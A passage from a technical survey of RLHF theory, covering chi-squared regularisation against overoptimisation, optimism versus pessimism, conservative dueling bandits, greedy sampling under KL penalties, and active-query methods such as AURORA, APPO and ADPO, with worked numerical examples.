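Cen and colleagues prove that their method matches the rates of its counterparts in standard reinforcement learning with either sign, optimistic or pessimistic. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives an offline guarantee for the plain estimate when the objective includes a fixed KL penalty.

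### A penalty that measures coverage

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed that as a model trains against a learned reward, the true reward first rises and then falls, an effect called overoptimisation. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) prove that the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this by keeping the model near the reference policy, is too weak to do so.

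Suppose the reference model produces a certain response once in a million samples, and the reward estimated for it from the data is too high by 1. A policy that always produces this response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from the reference. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the erroneous gain of 1, and the optimal policy produces the response more than 99% of the time.

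Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty. With $w(y) = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, it is $\beta D$ for

$$D = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w(y)-1)^2\big],$$

which is about 500,000 for the same policy. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives $r = \beta(w + \log w)$ plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. In the DPO loss, one therefore replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w$, a one-line change. In the example, this raises the rare response's probability from one in a million to only about 18 in a million.

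The quantity $D$ is closely related to the design matrix. If both responses in each of $n$ comparisons come independently from the reference policy, and every response has its own feature, then

$$\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\|^2_{V^{-1}} \approx \frac{D}{n}.$$

The pessimistic estimate would subtract $\rho\sqrt{D/n}$, which is at most $\beta D + \rho^2/(4\beta n)$. The penalty $\beta D$ therefore covers the error bar up to a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows, so developers do not have to compute a confidence set. This explains how Huang and colleagues can guarantee good performance when the data cover only a single target policy. However, the method penalises a rare response just as heavily when its high estimate is correct.

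### The two ends of one confidence set

Optimism and pessimism can use the same estimate, design matrix and radius:

| | Optimism | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a policy | Highest value in the confidence set | Lowest value in the confidence set |
| The loss depends on the uncertainty about | The chosen policy | The best policy |
| What keeps the loss small | Trying the chosen policy | Data that already cover the best policy |
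| Effect of the extra term in DPO | Makes calibration responses less likely | Makes baseline responses more likely |

Pessimism fails when the agent collects its own data, for the reason given in the second row. Suppose response B from the opening example is really worth 2. A pessimistic online agent still picks A, because A's lower bound of 0.87 is higher than B's −0.83. Each further comparison of A with the standard response brings A's lower bound closer to 1, while B's never changes. The agent therefore never tries B and loses 1 per round, whereas an optimistic agent would try B at once.

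### Exploring without falling far below a baseline

Some systems have to explore while people see every comparison. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) uses optimism to find promising options and a pessimistic test to decide whether to show them. In each round, the agent chooses two of $K$ available options, which include a trusted baseline. An option's score $s$ is its probability of beating the best available option, so it is at most one half. After every round, the total score of the better options from all pairs so far must be at least $1-\xi$ times the baseline's total over the same rounds, where $\xi$ is a chosen tolerance.

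Conservative algorithms for bandits with observed rewards keep a lower bound on the total reward so far. Deb and colleagues prove that using this bound unchanged with comparisons can lead to regret proportional to $T$, even if the agent knows the baseline's rewards exactly. This is because comparisons measure the difference between two options' rewards, while the total depends on their average, which may stay uncertain forever. Scores avoid this problem because they depend only on differences.

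For linear rewards, their algorithm MaxInP-BC works as follows:

1. It keeps every option that could still be the best and proposes the most uncertain pair among them, much like the candidate rule of Pacchiano and colleagues.
2. The pair's uncertainty gives an upper limit $c$ on its regret, so its better option has a score of at least $\frac12-\frac c4$.
3. The agent keeps a safety budget that starts at zero. Showing the proposed pair changes the budget by $\frac12-\frac c4-(1-\xi)s_b$, where $s_b$ is the baseline's score. The agent shows the pair only if the budget stays at or above zero.
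4. Otherwise it shows the baseline next to the candidate whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain, and adds $\xi s_b$ to the budget.

The second option in step 4 matters because comparing the baseline with itself would reveal nothing, so the agent would stop learning when it is too uncertain to explore. By the triangle inequality, the replacement pair keeps at least half the uncertainty of the proposed one. If the baseline is 1 worse than the best option and the tolerance is 5%, a proposed pair with $c = 2$ uses 0.255 of the budget, and each fallback adds 0.013. Starting from an empty budget, the agent would need 19 fallbacks before it could show the pair, or fewer if their answers reduce $c$.

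Theorem 3.1 assumes a Bradley–Terry rater, linear bounded rewards and known baseline scores, which known bounds can replace. With high probability the constraint holds in every round, and the regret is at most of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt T + \frac{\Delta\,\kappa^2d^2}{\xi^2s_{\min}^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta$ bounds the baseline's shortfall in reward and $s_{\min}$ is the corresponding lowest score. The abstract gives the first term a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, but the theorem has $\kappa$. The second term does not grow with $T$, so Deb and colleagues call the price of safety negligible over long horizons. With $d = 10$, $R = \Delta = 1$ and $\xi = 0.05$, however, it is about 14 million, and the first term overtakes it only after some 80 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

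The constraint added much less regret in their simulations, which ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems with 10 features, 50 options and a tolerance of 5%. Without the constraint, the average total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. With MaxInP-BC, it never fell below 99%, and regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained method. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. A second algorithm, for general reward functions, also met its constraint, which had a tolerance of 2%, with 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart. For MaxInP-BC, Deb and colleagues used a twentieth of the theoretical confidence radius, so the theorem does not guarantee the safety they observed.

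The constraint also protects users less than its name suggests. Only the better option in each pair counts, so the agent may show a very poor option next to the baseline, and it can use a budget built up in good rounds to show two bad options together. Deb and colleagues leave open how to protect every round and how to extend the method to policies that act over many steps.

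## When a penalty for leaving the reference policy makes plain estimates enough

An optimistic agent raises its reward estimates before acting on them, and a pessimistic agent lowers them. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an agent needs neither correction if a fixed KL penalty discourages it from leaving a reference policy. Its regret then grows like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$, and with a fixed dataset it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ comparisons instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. Both bounds contain a constant that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens and is enormous for penalties as weak as those used in practice.

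The online algorithm is for one-step problems with prompts. In round $t$ the agent does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy $\hat\pi_t$ and one from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and asks the rater which is better.
2. It computes the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r_t$ from all answers so far.
3. It sets $\hat\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r_t(x,y)/\beta}$, the best policy for $J_\beta$ if the estimate were exact.

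The method is greedy because it uses the estimate unchanged, but its policy is still random. In the first example, with options A, B and C, a greedy learner never tried C. If the reference policy picks each option equally often, C now appears as the second option in a third of rounds, whatever the agent's estimate of C.

### The bounded likelihood ratio

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for a reward function $r$ satisfies

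$$\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. So does $Z(x)$, because it is the average of the numerator over responses from the reference policy. The ratio is therefore between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response and every reward function. Without a penalty, the ratio has no such limit, because the best policy may always choose a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

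The bound means that the reference policy produces every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times as often as any policy that could be optimal. The reward estimate's mean squared error on responses from any such policy is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its error on responses from the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$ this factor is only about 2.7, so the agent does not need a special rule to find the responses that matter.

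### Why the regret is logarithmic

Greedy sampling explores enough because the ratio is bounded. The faster rate comes from another effect of the penalty, which *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) was the first to exploit. Since $J_\beta(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the agent's loss is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. An error of $e(y)$ in the estimated reward shifts the log-probability of $y$ by $e(y)/\beta$, up to a constant. For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half their variance, so the loss is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, which shrinks with the square of the error.

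Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy picks each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the agent overestimates one of them by 0.1, it picks that response 73% of the time and loses 0.011. If it overestimates by 0.05, it loses 0.003, about a quarter as much. Without a penalty, an agent that is wrong about which response is better always picks the worse one, so it can lose as much as its error in estimating the gap between them.

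Errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. Over 10,000 rounds, the terms $1/\sqrt t$ add up to about 199, while their squares, $1/t$, add up to about 10. Regret therefore grows like $\sqrt T$ when it scales with the sum of the errors, but like $\log T$ when it scales with the sum of their squares.

For errors of any size, Lemma 3.9 of Zhao and colleagues gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \le \frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{mid}}}\big[e(x,y)^2\big],$$

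where $\pi_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the best policy for some reward function between the estimate and the truth. The bound is useful only for errors smaller than $\beta$, since $e^2/\beta$ is larger than $e$ otherwise. Their lower bound from the same paper has the same limit. For $\beta < 1/4$ and $\epsilon < 1/256$, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\epsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}$$

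comparisons on some problem, where $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the reward class. The first term is the smaller one only if $\epsilon < \beta$, so the fast rate disappears as the penalty weakens.

### The two guarantees

The theorems in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* assume a Bradley–Terry rater, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite class of $N$ reward functions that contains the true one. If $D$ is the eluder dimension of the class, the online regret in $J_\beta$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, of order

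$$e^{1/\beta}D\log(NT/\delta).$$

The proof in the appendix gives a larger factor, $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, because it must replace $\pi_{\mathrm{mid}}$, which the agent never ran, with $\hat\pi_t$, which supplied the data. Both policies are within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy, so they are within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other.

The regret in the theorem includes only the loss of $\hat\pi_t$. The reference policy supplies the second response in every round and never improves. If regret included both policies, as in the standard definition for comparisons, it would grow in proportion to $T$ unless the reference policy were optimal.

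In the offline setting, the agent computes the same estimate once and returns the best policy for it. It reaches suboptimality $\epsilon$ in $J_\beta$ with

$$\frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}\,C\log(N/\delta)}{\beta\,\epsilon}$$

comparisons. Here $C$ is the largest ratio between how often two independent draws from the reference policy produce a given pair and how often that pair appears in the data. (The proof changes the distribution of only one response in each pair, so $e^{1/\beta}$ would be enough here.) For a million candidate reward functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with $C = 1$, the formula gives about 20,000 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{13}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

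If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, $C$ is 1. An agent that never uses an answer to choose its next comparison therefore also achieves the fast rate, with a bound at least as good as the online one in all but the simplest classes. The two theorems show that plain estimates are enough under a KL penalty, but they do not show any benefit from collecting data online.

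### Preferences without a reward

The same argument works when no reward function explains the rater's answers, as with preferences that form a cycle. The agent then plays a game against an opponent. Its payoff is its probability of winning the comparison, minus $\beta$ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus $\beta$ times the opponent's. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both sides play the same policy:

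$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi^*)/\beta},$$

where $P(y\succ\pi^*)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\pi^*$. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium picks each option a third of the time. Every option then wins half its comparisons against this mixture.

Winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the likelihood ratio has the same bound as before. The agent fits a preference function by maximum likelihood, plays the equilibrium policy for that function, and draws the second response from the reference policy. Suboptimality is how far the agent's payoff falls below the equilibrium value when it faces the opponent that exploits it best. Regret is again of order $\log T$ online, and $1/\epsilon$ comparisons suffice offline. Ye and colleagues obtained the best earlier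 rates, $\sqrt T$ and $1/\epsilon^2$, in 2024 with optimism and pessimism.

The constant is much worse than with a reward, because an error in the estimate also changes the opponent's best reply. The theorem gives a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but the proof yields up to $e^{9/\beta}/\beta^3$. At $\beta = 1$, $e^{9/\beta}$ is about 8,100, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about $10^{39}$. The equilibrium also has no closed form, since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of the formula. The simulations compute it by applying the formula repeatedly.

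### What optimism saves

The 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues had already reached fast rates with plain estimates, but it needed good coverage. Their method first compares responses from the reference policy until the reward error is below $\beta$ on every response, up to a constant for each prompt. It then samples from the optimal policy for this estimate and refits the reward to all the data. After the first stage, $\pi_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is within a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, of the policy that supplies the new data, which removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

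For rewards between 0 and $R$, the first stage takes on the order of $C_{\mathrm{err}}\,e^R\log N/\beta^2$ comparisons and the second $e^R\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$. The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{err}}$ compares the largest squared error a reward function can make on a single response with its average squared error under the reference policy. It does not multiply $1/\epsilon$, so poor coverage adds a number of comparisons that does not depend on $\epsilon$. That number is huge if the reference policy almost never produces some response and its reward cannot be inferred from other responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the coverage assumption, and its bound has the exponential factor instead.

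Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both with optimism. Their agent adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimate before it computes the policy. With high probability, the resulting estimate is too high for every response. The proof shows that the bound on the loss is then largest at the agent's own policy, so it can replace $\pi_{\mathrm{mid}}$ with that policy at no cost. The regret is of order

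$$\frac{D\log(NT/\delta)}{\beta},$$

which grows only linearly in $1/\beta$. They extend this to tasks with $H$ steps, where the bound gains a factor of $H^2$. Their agent observes numerical rewards, however, and they say without proof that the result carries over to comparisons. In the offline setting, a separate 2025 paper by Zhao, Ji and colleagues obtained the $1/\epsilon$ rate with pessimism.

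The table compares how the regret bounds depend on $\beta$, leaving out all other factors.

| $\beta$ | Greedy, as stated: $e^{1/\beta}$ | Greedy, as proved: $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ | Optimistic, observed rewards: $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 1,200 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | $5\times10^9$ | 10 |
| 0.02 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $10^{45}$ | 50 |

According to Li and Yan, the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI, were around 0.01 and 0.02. Even with $\beta = 0.1$ and the smaller factor, $22{,}000\log T$ falls below $\sqrt T$ only after about $3\times10^{11}$ rounds.

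*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* tested much stronger penalties in simulations with six options, five-dimensional features and random prompts, and ran each simulation five times. At $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling and the optimistic methods converged at similar speeds, although greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also converged at $\beta = 1/2$ and $1/3$. Exploration is easy at $\beta = 1$ because no optimal policy can produce an option more than 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does. These results are therefore little evidence of how greedy sampling performs under a penalty fifty times weaker.

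The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The earlier one-in-a-million example, with responses worth 0 and 1, shows that it is unavoidable if the agent breaks ties badly. Comparing the worse response with itself fits every reward function equally well, so the agent may keep assuming that the two responses are equally good. It then takes about half a million rounds to sample the better one. At $\beta = 0.05$ it loses 0.31 per round in $J_\beta$, or about 155,000 in total. An optimistic agent would assume that the untried response is worth 1 and almost certainly try it in the next round. If the reference probability is instead $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$, the agent that assumes equality loses about 1/2 per round for about $\frac12e^{1/(2\beta)}$ rounds, so its regret grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

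### Rescaling the reward

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If rewards span a range of $R$, the likelihood ratio can reach $e^{R/\beta}$. Dividing both the rewards and $\beta$ by the same number leaves every optimal policy unchanged. At $\beta = 0.02$, the bound is $5\times10^{21}$ for a range of 1 but 148 for a range of 0.1.

The rater's error rate fixes the reward scale, so rescaling does not make the problem easier. If the rater prefers the worst response to the best one in only 5% of comparisons, $R$ is about 3, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio can reach about $10^{13}$.

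The range also matters for the apparent conflict with Li and Yan, who prove that an optimistic agent can fail for a long time if it draws its second option from the reference policy. Their example needs a range of at least 2, while the greedy theorems assume 1, but the two results would be compatible even with the same range. Li and Yan prove failure for at most $1/q$ rounds, where $q$ is the reference policy's probability of each good option, and they require $1/q \le e^{R/\beta}$. A regret bound with a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ allows the agent to fail for that long. With $R = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $q = 1/10{,}000$, their proof covers at most 10,000 rounds, while $e^{R/\beta}$ is about $3\times10^{43}$. Plain estimates have the same underlying difficulty, since maximum likelihood cannot rank two good options if both have won every comparison with a poor one.

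### The penalised optimum and the best response

An agent can have low regret in $J_\beta$ without finding the best response. In the one-in-a-million example, at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for $J_\beta$ produces the better response only 2.2% of the time. An agent that stays at the reference policy for 10,000 rounds has a regret of about 22 in $J_\beta$, but it receives nearly 10,000 less reward than an agent that always gives the better response.

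The average reward of the penalised optimum falls short of the best response by at most $\beta\log(1/q)$, where $q is now the reference policy's probability of that response, because always giving the best response is itself a policy, with a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 when $q$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be about 0.007, and $e^{1/\beta}$ is then about $10^{60}$. An optimistic agent with the linear factor would do much better, but its fast rate holds for a fixed penalised objective and does not carry over to the search for the best response. With $\beta = \epsilon/\log(1/q)$, its requirement of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ samples becomes $\log(1/q)/\epsilon^2$.

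### The base model's coverage

The exponential factor is a worst case over reference policies. The quantity that matters in a particular problem is how much more often the optimal policy produces a response than the reference policy does:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le e^{R/\beta}.$$

This is roughly how many responses one must draw from the reference model before a good one appears by chance. In the example, it is about a million at $\beta = 0.05$, far below the bound of $5\times10^8$.

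Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count reward queries separately from computation, which they measure by the number of responses an algorithm draws from the model. They study numerical rewards and policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$, and say their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

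Learning can take few queries even when coverage is poor. In the worst case, Online DPO needs at least on the order of $\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}}, e^{R/\beta}\}$ queries, while the optimistic method XPO needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ in this setting whatever the coverage. But an algorithm that needs few queries may still have to generate many responses. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework must, in the worst case, draw at least on the order of $\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}}, e^{R/\beta}\}$ responses, even if it can sample from any policy in the class.

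Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, achieves both aims when coverage is good. It does extra computation when generating responses, using the base model to narrow the search and favouring responses that help it explore. The number of queries is polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\epsilon$ and does not depend on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, while the running time is polynomial in $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and the number of queries.

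Changing only the training objective, as XPO does, cannot achieve this in general. Such methods usually explore with policies from the class and return one of them. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that does this can be efficient in both queries and running time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling because the distribution it explores with can be outside the class.

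Exploring within a response can reduce the computation further. Suppose a good answer has 20 tokens, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The model then produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts, but each correct next token once in two. Under additional assumptions about how features represent future value, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on coverage of single tokens rather than whole responses. The algorithm must be able to return to a partial response and try different continuations, which is easy with text.

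## Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Most of the algorithms described so far ask the rater a question in every round, although many of the answers only confirm what the agent already knows. With a threshold rule, the agent skips those questions. It runs both policies, measures how much the plausible reward functions disagree about the two trajectories, and asks only if the disagreement exceeds a query threshold $u$.

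### Averaging the disagreement of random reward functions

Wu and Sun use a threshold rule in both PR-LSVI and PbTS. To decide whether to ask about a pair with feature difference $x$, PR-LSVI takes two further draws, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, from the Gaussian that supplies its sampled rewards, and averages the difference between their predictions over many repetitions. With covariance $\sigma_r^2V_t^{-1}$, the average has a simple form:

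$$\mathbb E\,\big|\langle\theta-\theta', x\rangle\big| = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\sigma_r\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

PbTS applies the same rule to draws from its posterior.

In the earlier example, the agent had asked 24 questions about politeness and none about accuracy. Let $\sigma_r = 1$ and $u = 0.5$. For two responses that differ by one unit of politeness, the disagreement is $1.13 \times 0.2 = 0.23$, so the agent does not ask. For two responses that differ by one unit of accuracy, it is 1.13, so the agent asks. After five answers about accuracy, the disagreement falls to 0.46 and the agent stops asking about it.

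The rater picks the politer response only 75% of the time, so each answer about politeness is still hard to predict. But the agent already has a good estimate of that percentage, and one more answer would hardly change it. The rule depends on the agent's uncertainty about the reward gap, so the agent also stops asking about two responses once it knows they are equally good, even though the rater is equally likely to pick either one.

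The elliptical potential lemma limits the number of questions. Each question concerns a pair whose squared uncertainty exceeds $\pi u^2/(4\sigma_r^2)$, and these squared uncertainties sum to at most order $d\log T$. Since $\sigma_r^2$ is of order $d(\kappa+B^2)$, the agent asks at most order $d^2(\kappa+B^2)/u^2$ questions, up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 4.2 (2023) gives the looser bound $d^4(\kappa+B^2)^2/u^2$, under the assumptions already described for PR-LSVI. Skipping questions adds a term of order $uT\sqrt d$ to the regret.

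### The trade-off between regret and questions

Set $u = T^{-a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1/2. If we keep only the dependence on $T$, the regret is of order $T^{1-a}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{2a}$. For $T = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, this gives:

| $a$ | Threshold $u$ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 464 | 464 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
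| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

At $a = 1/2$, the bound allows a question in every round, so it does not guarantee fewer questions. Lowering $a$ to $1/4$ cuts the number of questions by 99% and raises the regret tenfold.

A much cruder rule has the same worst-case rates. The agent asks in each of the first $Q$ rounds, then picks one of its policies from those rounds at random and uses it for the rest of the run. If its regret over the first $Q$ rounds is of order $\sqrt Q$, it then loses about $1/\sqrt Q$ per round on average, or $T/\sqrt Q$ in total, which is $T^{1-a}$ for $Q = T^{2a}$. A threshold is more useful when unfamiliar prompts appear late in the run, because it makes the agent start asking again.

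Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that no algorithm can improve on these rates. Their Theorem 5 shows that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt A\,T^{1-a}$ on every one-step problem with $A$ options, then on some such problem it must ask at least on the order of $T^{2a}$ questions on average.

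The idea of the proof is that an agent needs many answers to detect a small gap, but loses a lot over time if it ignores the gap. For example, if $T = 10{,}000$ and $a = 1/4$, the gap between two options is $T^{-a} = 0.1$. The first option is better in one possible world, and the second is better in the other. With the proof's linear preference curve, the first option wins 55% of comparisons in one world and 45% in the other. After $n$ answers the standard error of the observed percentage is about $50/\sqrt n$ points, so the agent needs around 100 answers to tell the worlds apart. If it asks far fewer, it picks the worse option about half the time in at least one of them and loses about 500, which is of the same order as $T^{3/4} = 1{,}000$. In general, an agent needs about $T^{2a}$ answers to detect a gap of $T^{-a}$, and loses about $T^{1-a}$ if it ignores the gap.

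Sekhari and colleagues first make this argument for ordinary bandits in which the learner chooses whether to see each reward. They extend it to comparisons by having the learner try two options in turn and declare the one with the higher reward the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss.

The bounds match only in the power of $T$. For a million rounds, ten options and $a = 1/2$, the constants in the proof guarantee only about 260 questions.

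### AURORA: asking while more than one option could be best

In the problems behind the lower bound, the gap between the best option and the rest shrinks as $T$ grows. If the gap stays fixed at $\Delta$, an agent can find the best option with on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ answers and ask very little afterwards. AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, does this without knowing $\Delta$. For each prompt, it proceeds as follows:

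1. It keeps every preference function that stays close to its past predictions on the pairs it has asked about.
2. It lists the best option according to each of these functions.
3. If they all name the same option, it uses that option twice and does not ask.
4. Otherwise it draws two of the listed options and asks the rater to compare them.

At first, AURORA draws uniformly from the list. Once its estimated regret reaches a limit of order $\sqrt T$, it gives less probability to options with a larger estimated shortfall. With four options, 10,000 rounds and a confidence radius of $\rho = 1$, an option that seems 0.1 worse than the leader then has about a 4% chance of being drawn, and one that seems 0.5 worse has about a 1% chance.

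AURORA asks when the disagreement could change the choice, so it can make the opposite decision to a rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose the plausible values of the gap between two options are spread evenly from 1 to 3. Two random draws differ by 0.67 on average, so an agent using Wu and Sun's rule with $u = 0.5$ would ask. AURORA wouldn't, because the same option is better at every plausible value. If the values instead run from −0.1 to 0.3, the average disagreement is only 0.13, so the agent using Wu and Sun's rule wouldn't ask. AURORA would, because either option could be better.

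Theorem 1 (2023) assumes a known preference curve whose slope stays away from zero, and a class of transitive preference functions that contains the true one. It also assumes a regression method that predicts the answers well on any sequence of prompts, and a unique best option for every prompt, ahead of all others by at least $\Delta$. If $D$ is the eluder dimension of the class, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

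$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\Big\{\rho\sqrt{AT},\ \frac{A^2\rho^4D}{\Delta}\Big\}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim \min\Big\{T,\ \frac{A^3\rho^6D^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

For a finite class of $N$ functions, $\rho^2$ is of order $\log N$, ignoring its dependence on the confidence level. The proof uses the fact that when two options remain candidates, some pair of plausible functions must disagree by at least $\Delta$ about a pair of listed options. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

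With ten options, $D = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the gap-dependent bound on questions is 10 million, ignoring constants, logarithms and $\rho$, so it doesn't guarantee any saving in shorter runs. For longer runs, the proof gives the smaller bound $A^2\rho^2D/\Delta^2$, which is 100,000 here.

Few real problems have a gap for every prompt, because two responses may differ only in a comma. Theorem 3 allows $T_g$ rounds in which the gap is at most $g$, for any $g$, but this adds a term of order $T_g^2\rho^2/A$ to the bound on questions. With ten options and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that term exceeds $T$ once about 3% of rounds are near-ties, again ignoring constants and $\rho$.

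For tasks with $H$ steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step. The rater compares two actions by the total reward the rater would go on to earn after each. The bound on the number of questions grows by a factor of $H$. The agent can outperform the rater because it learns which action is best in each state, even if the rater's own policy would not choose it.

### APPO: using a known gap

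AURORA's bounds grow with the number of options, which is enormous for a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this dependence by assuming linear rewards and a known $\Delta$. In each round, its algorithm, APPO, draws a comparator uniformly at random and finds the option with the largest optimistic advantage over it. If the pair's uncertainty $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is at most $u$, APPO uses the pair without asking the rater. Otherwise, it draws a new first option from a policy that it improves gradually, and asks the rater to compare that option with the comparator.

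The threshold is low enough that when the learner doesn't ask about a pair, twice the pair's error bar is below $\Delta$. The optimistic choice falls short of the best option by at most twice its error bar, and every option except the best falls short by at least $\Delta$. The first option in a round without a question must therefore be the best one, so all the regret comes from rounds with a question.

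Theorem 5.1 (2024) also assumes bounded features and weights, and a known lower bound on the slope of the preference curve. With high probability, the regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of questions $d^2/\Delta^2$, and neither grows with $T$. These rates omit a factor of $\kappa^2$. For $d = 10$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $R = 1$, the bound on questions is about 10,000 without this factor and 260,000 with it, ignoring other constants and logarithms.

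Sekhari and colleagues also show that if an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every problem, it must eventually ask on the order of $(A/\Delta^2)\log T$ questions. This does not contradict APPO's bound, which never grows with $T$, because APPO does not meet that condition. It is only guaranteed to work for gaps of at least $\Delta$ and may fail with a fixed small probability.

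Ji and colleagues count regret only for the first option, since users will pick the better of the two responses. Regret over both options would grow in proportion to $T$ in most problems, as with greedy sampling.

### Active DPO with half the labels

For a neural network there is no exact $V_t$, so Ji and colleagues use a simpler rule in ADPO, their active version of DPO. The agent computes the reward gap implied by its current policy, $\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')$ with $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and asks the rater only if the absolute gap is below a threshold. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, as the text and the numbers of questions show.) At their threshold of 1.5, the agent asks unless it is at least 82% sure of the answer. For the other pairs, it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if the rater had given it.

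This rule differs from the one in the theory. A small estimated gap may mean that the agent has little information about the pair, or that it has good evidence that the two responses are about equally good. If a large estimated gap is wrong, the agent trains on its own mistake without ever querying the pair. Ji and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of ADPO to future work.

The ADPO experiments used a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs, so asking a question meant reading a stored label. The trained models were scored on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

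| Method | Labels used | Average of six tests | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels, best setting | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 61.84 |

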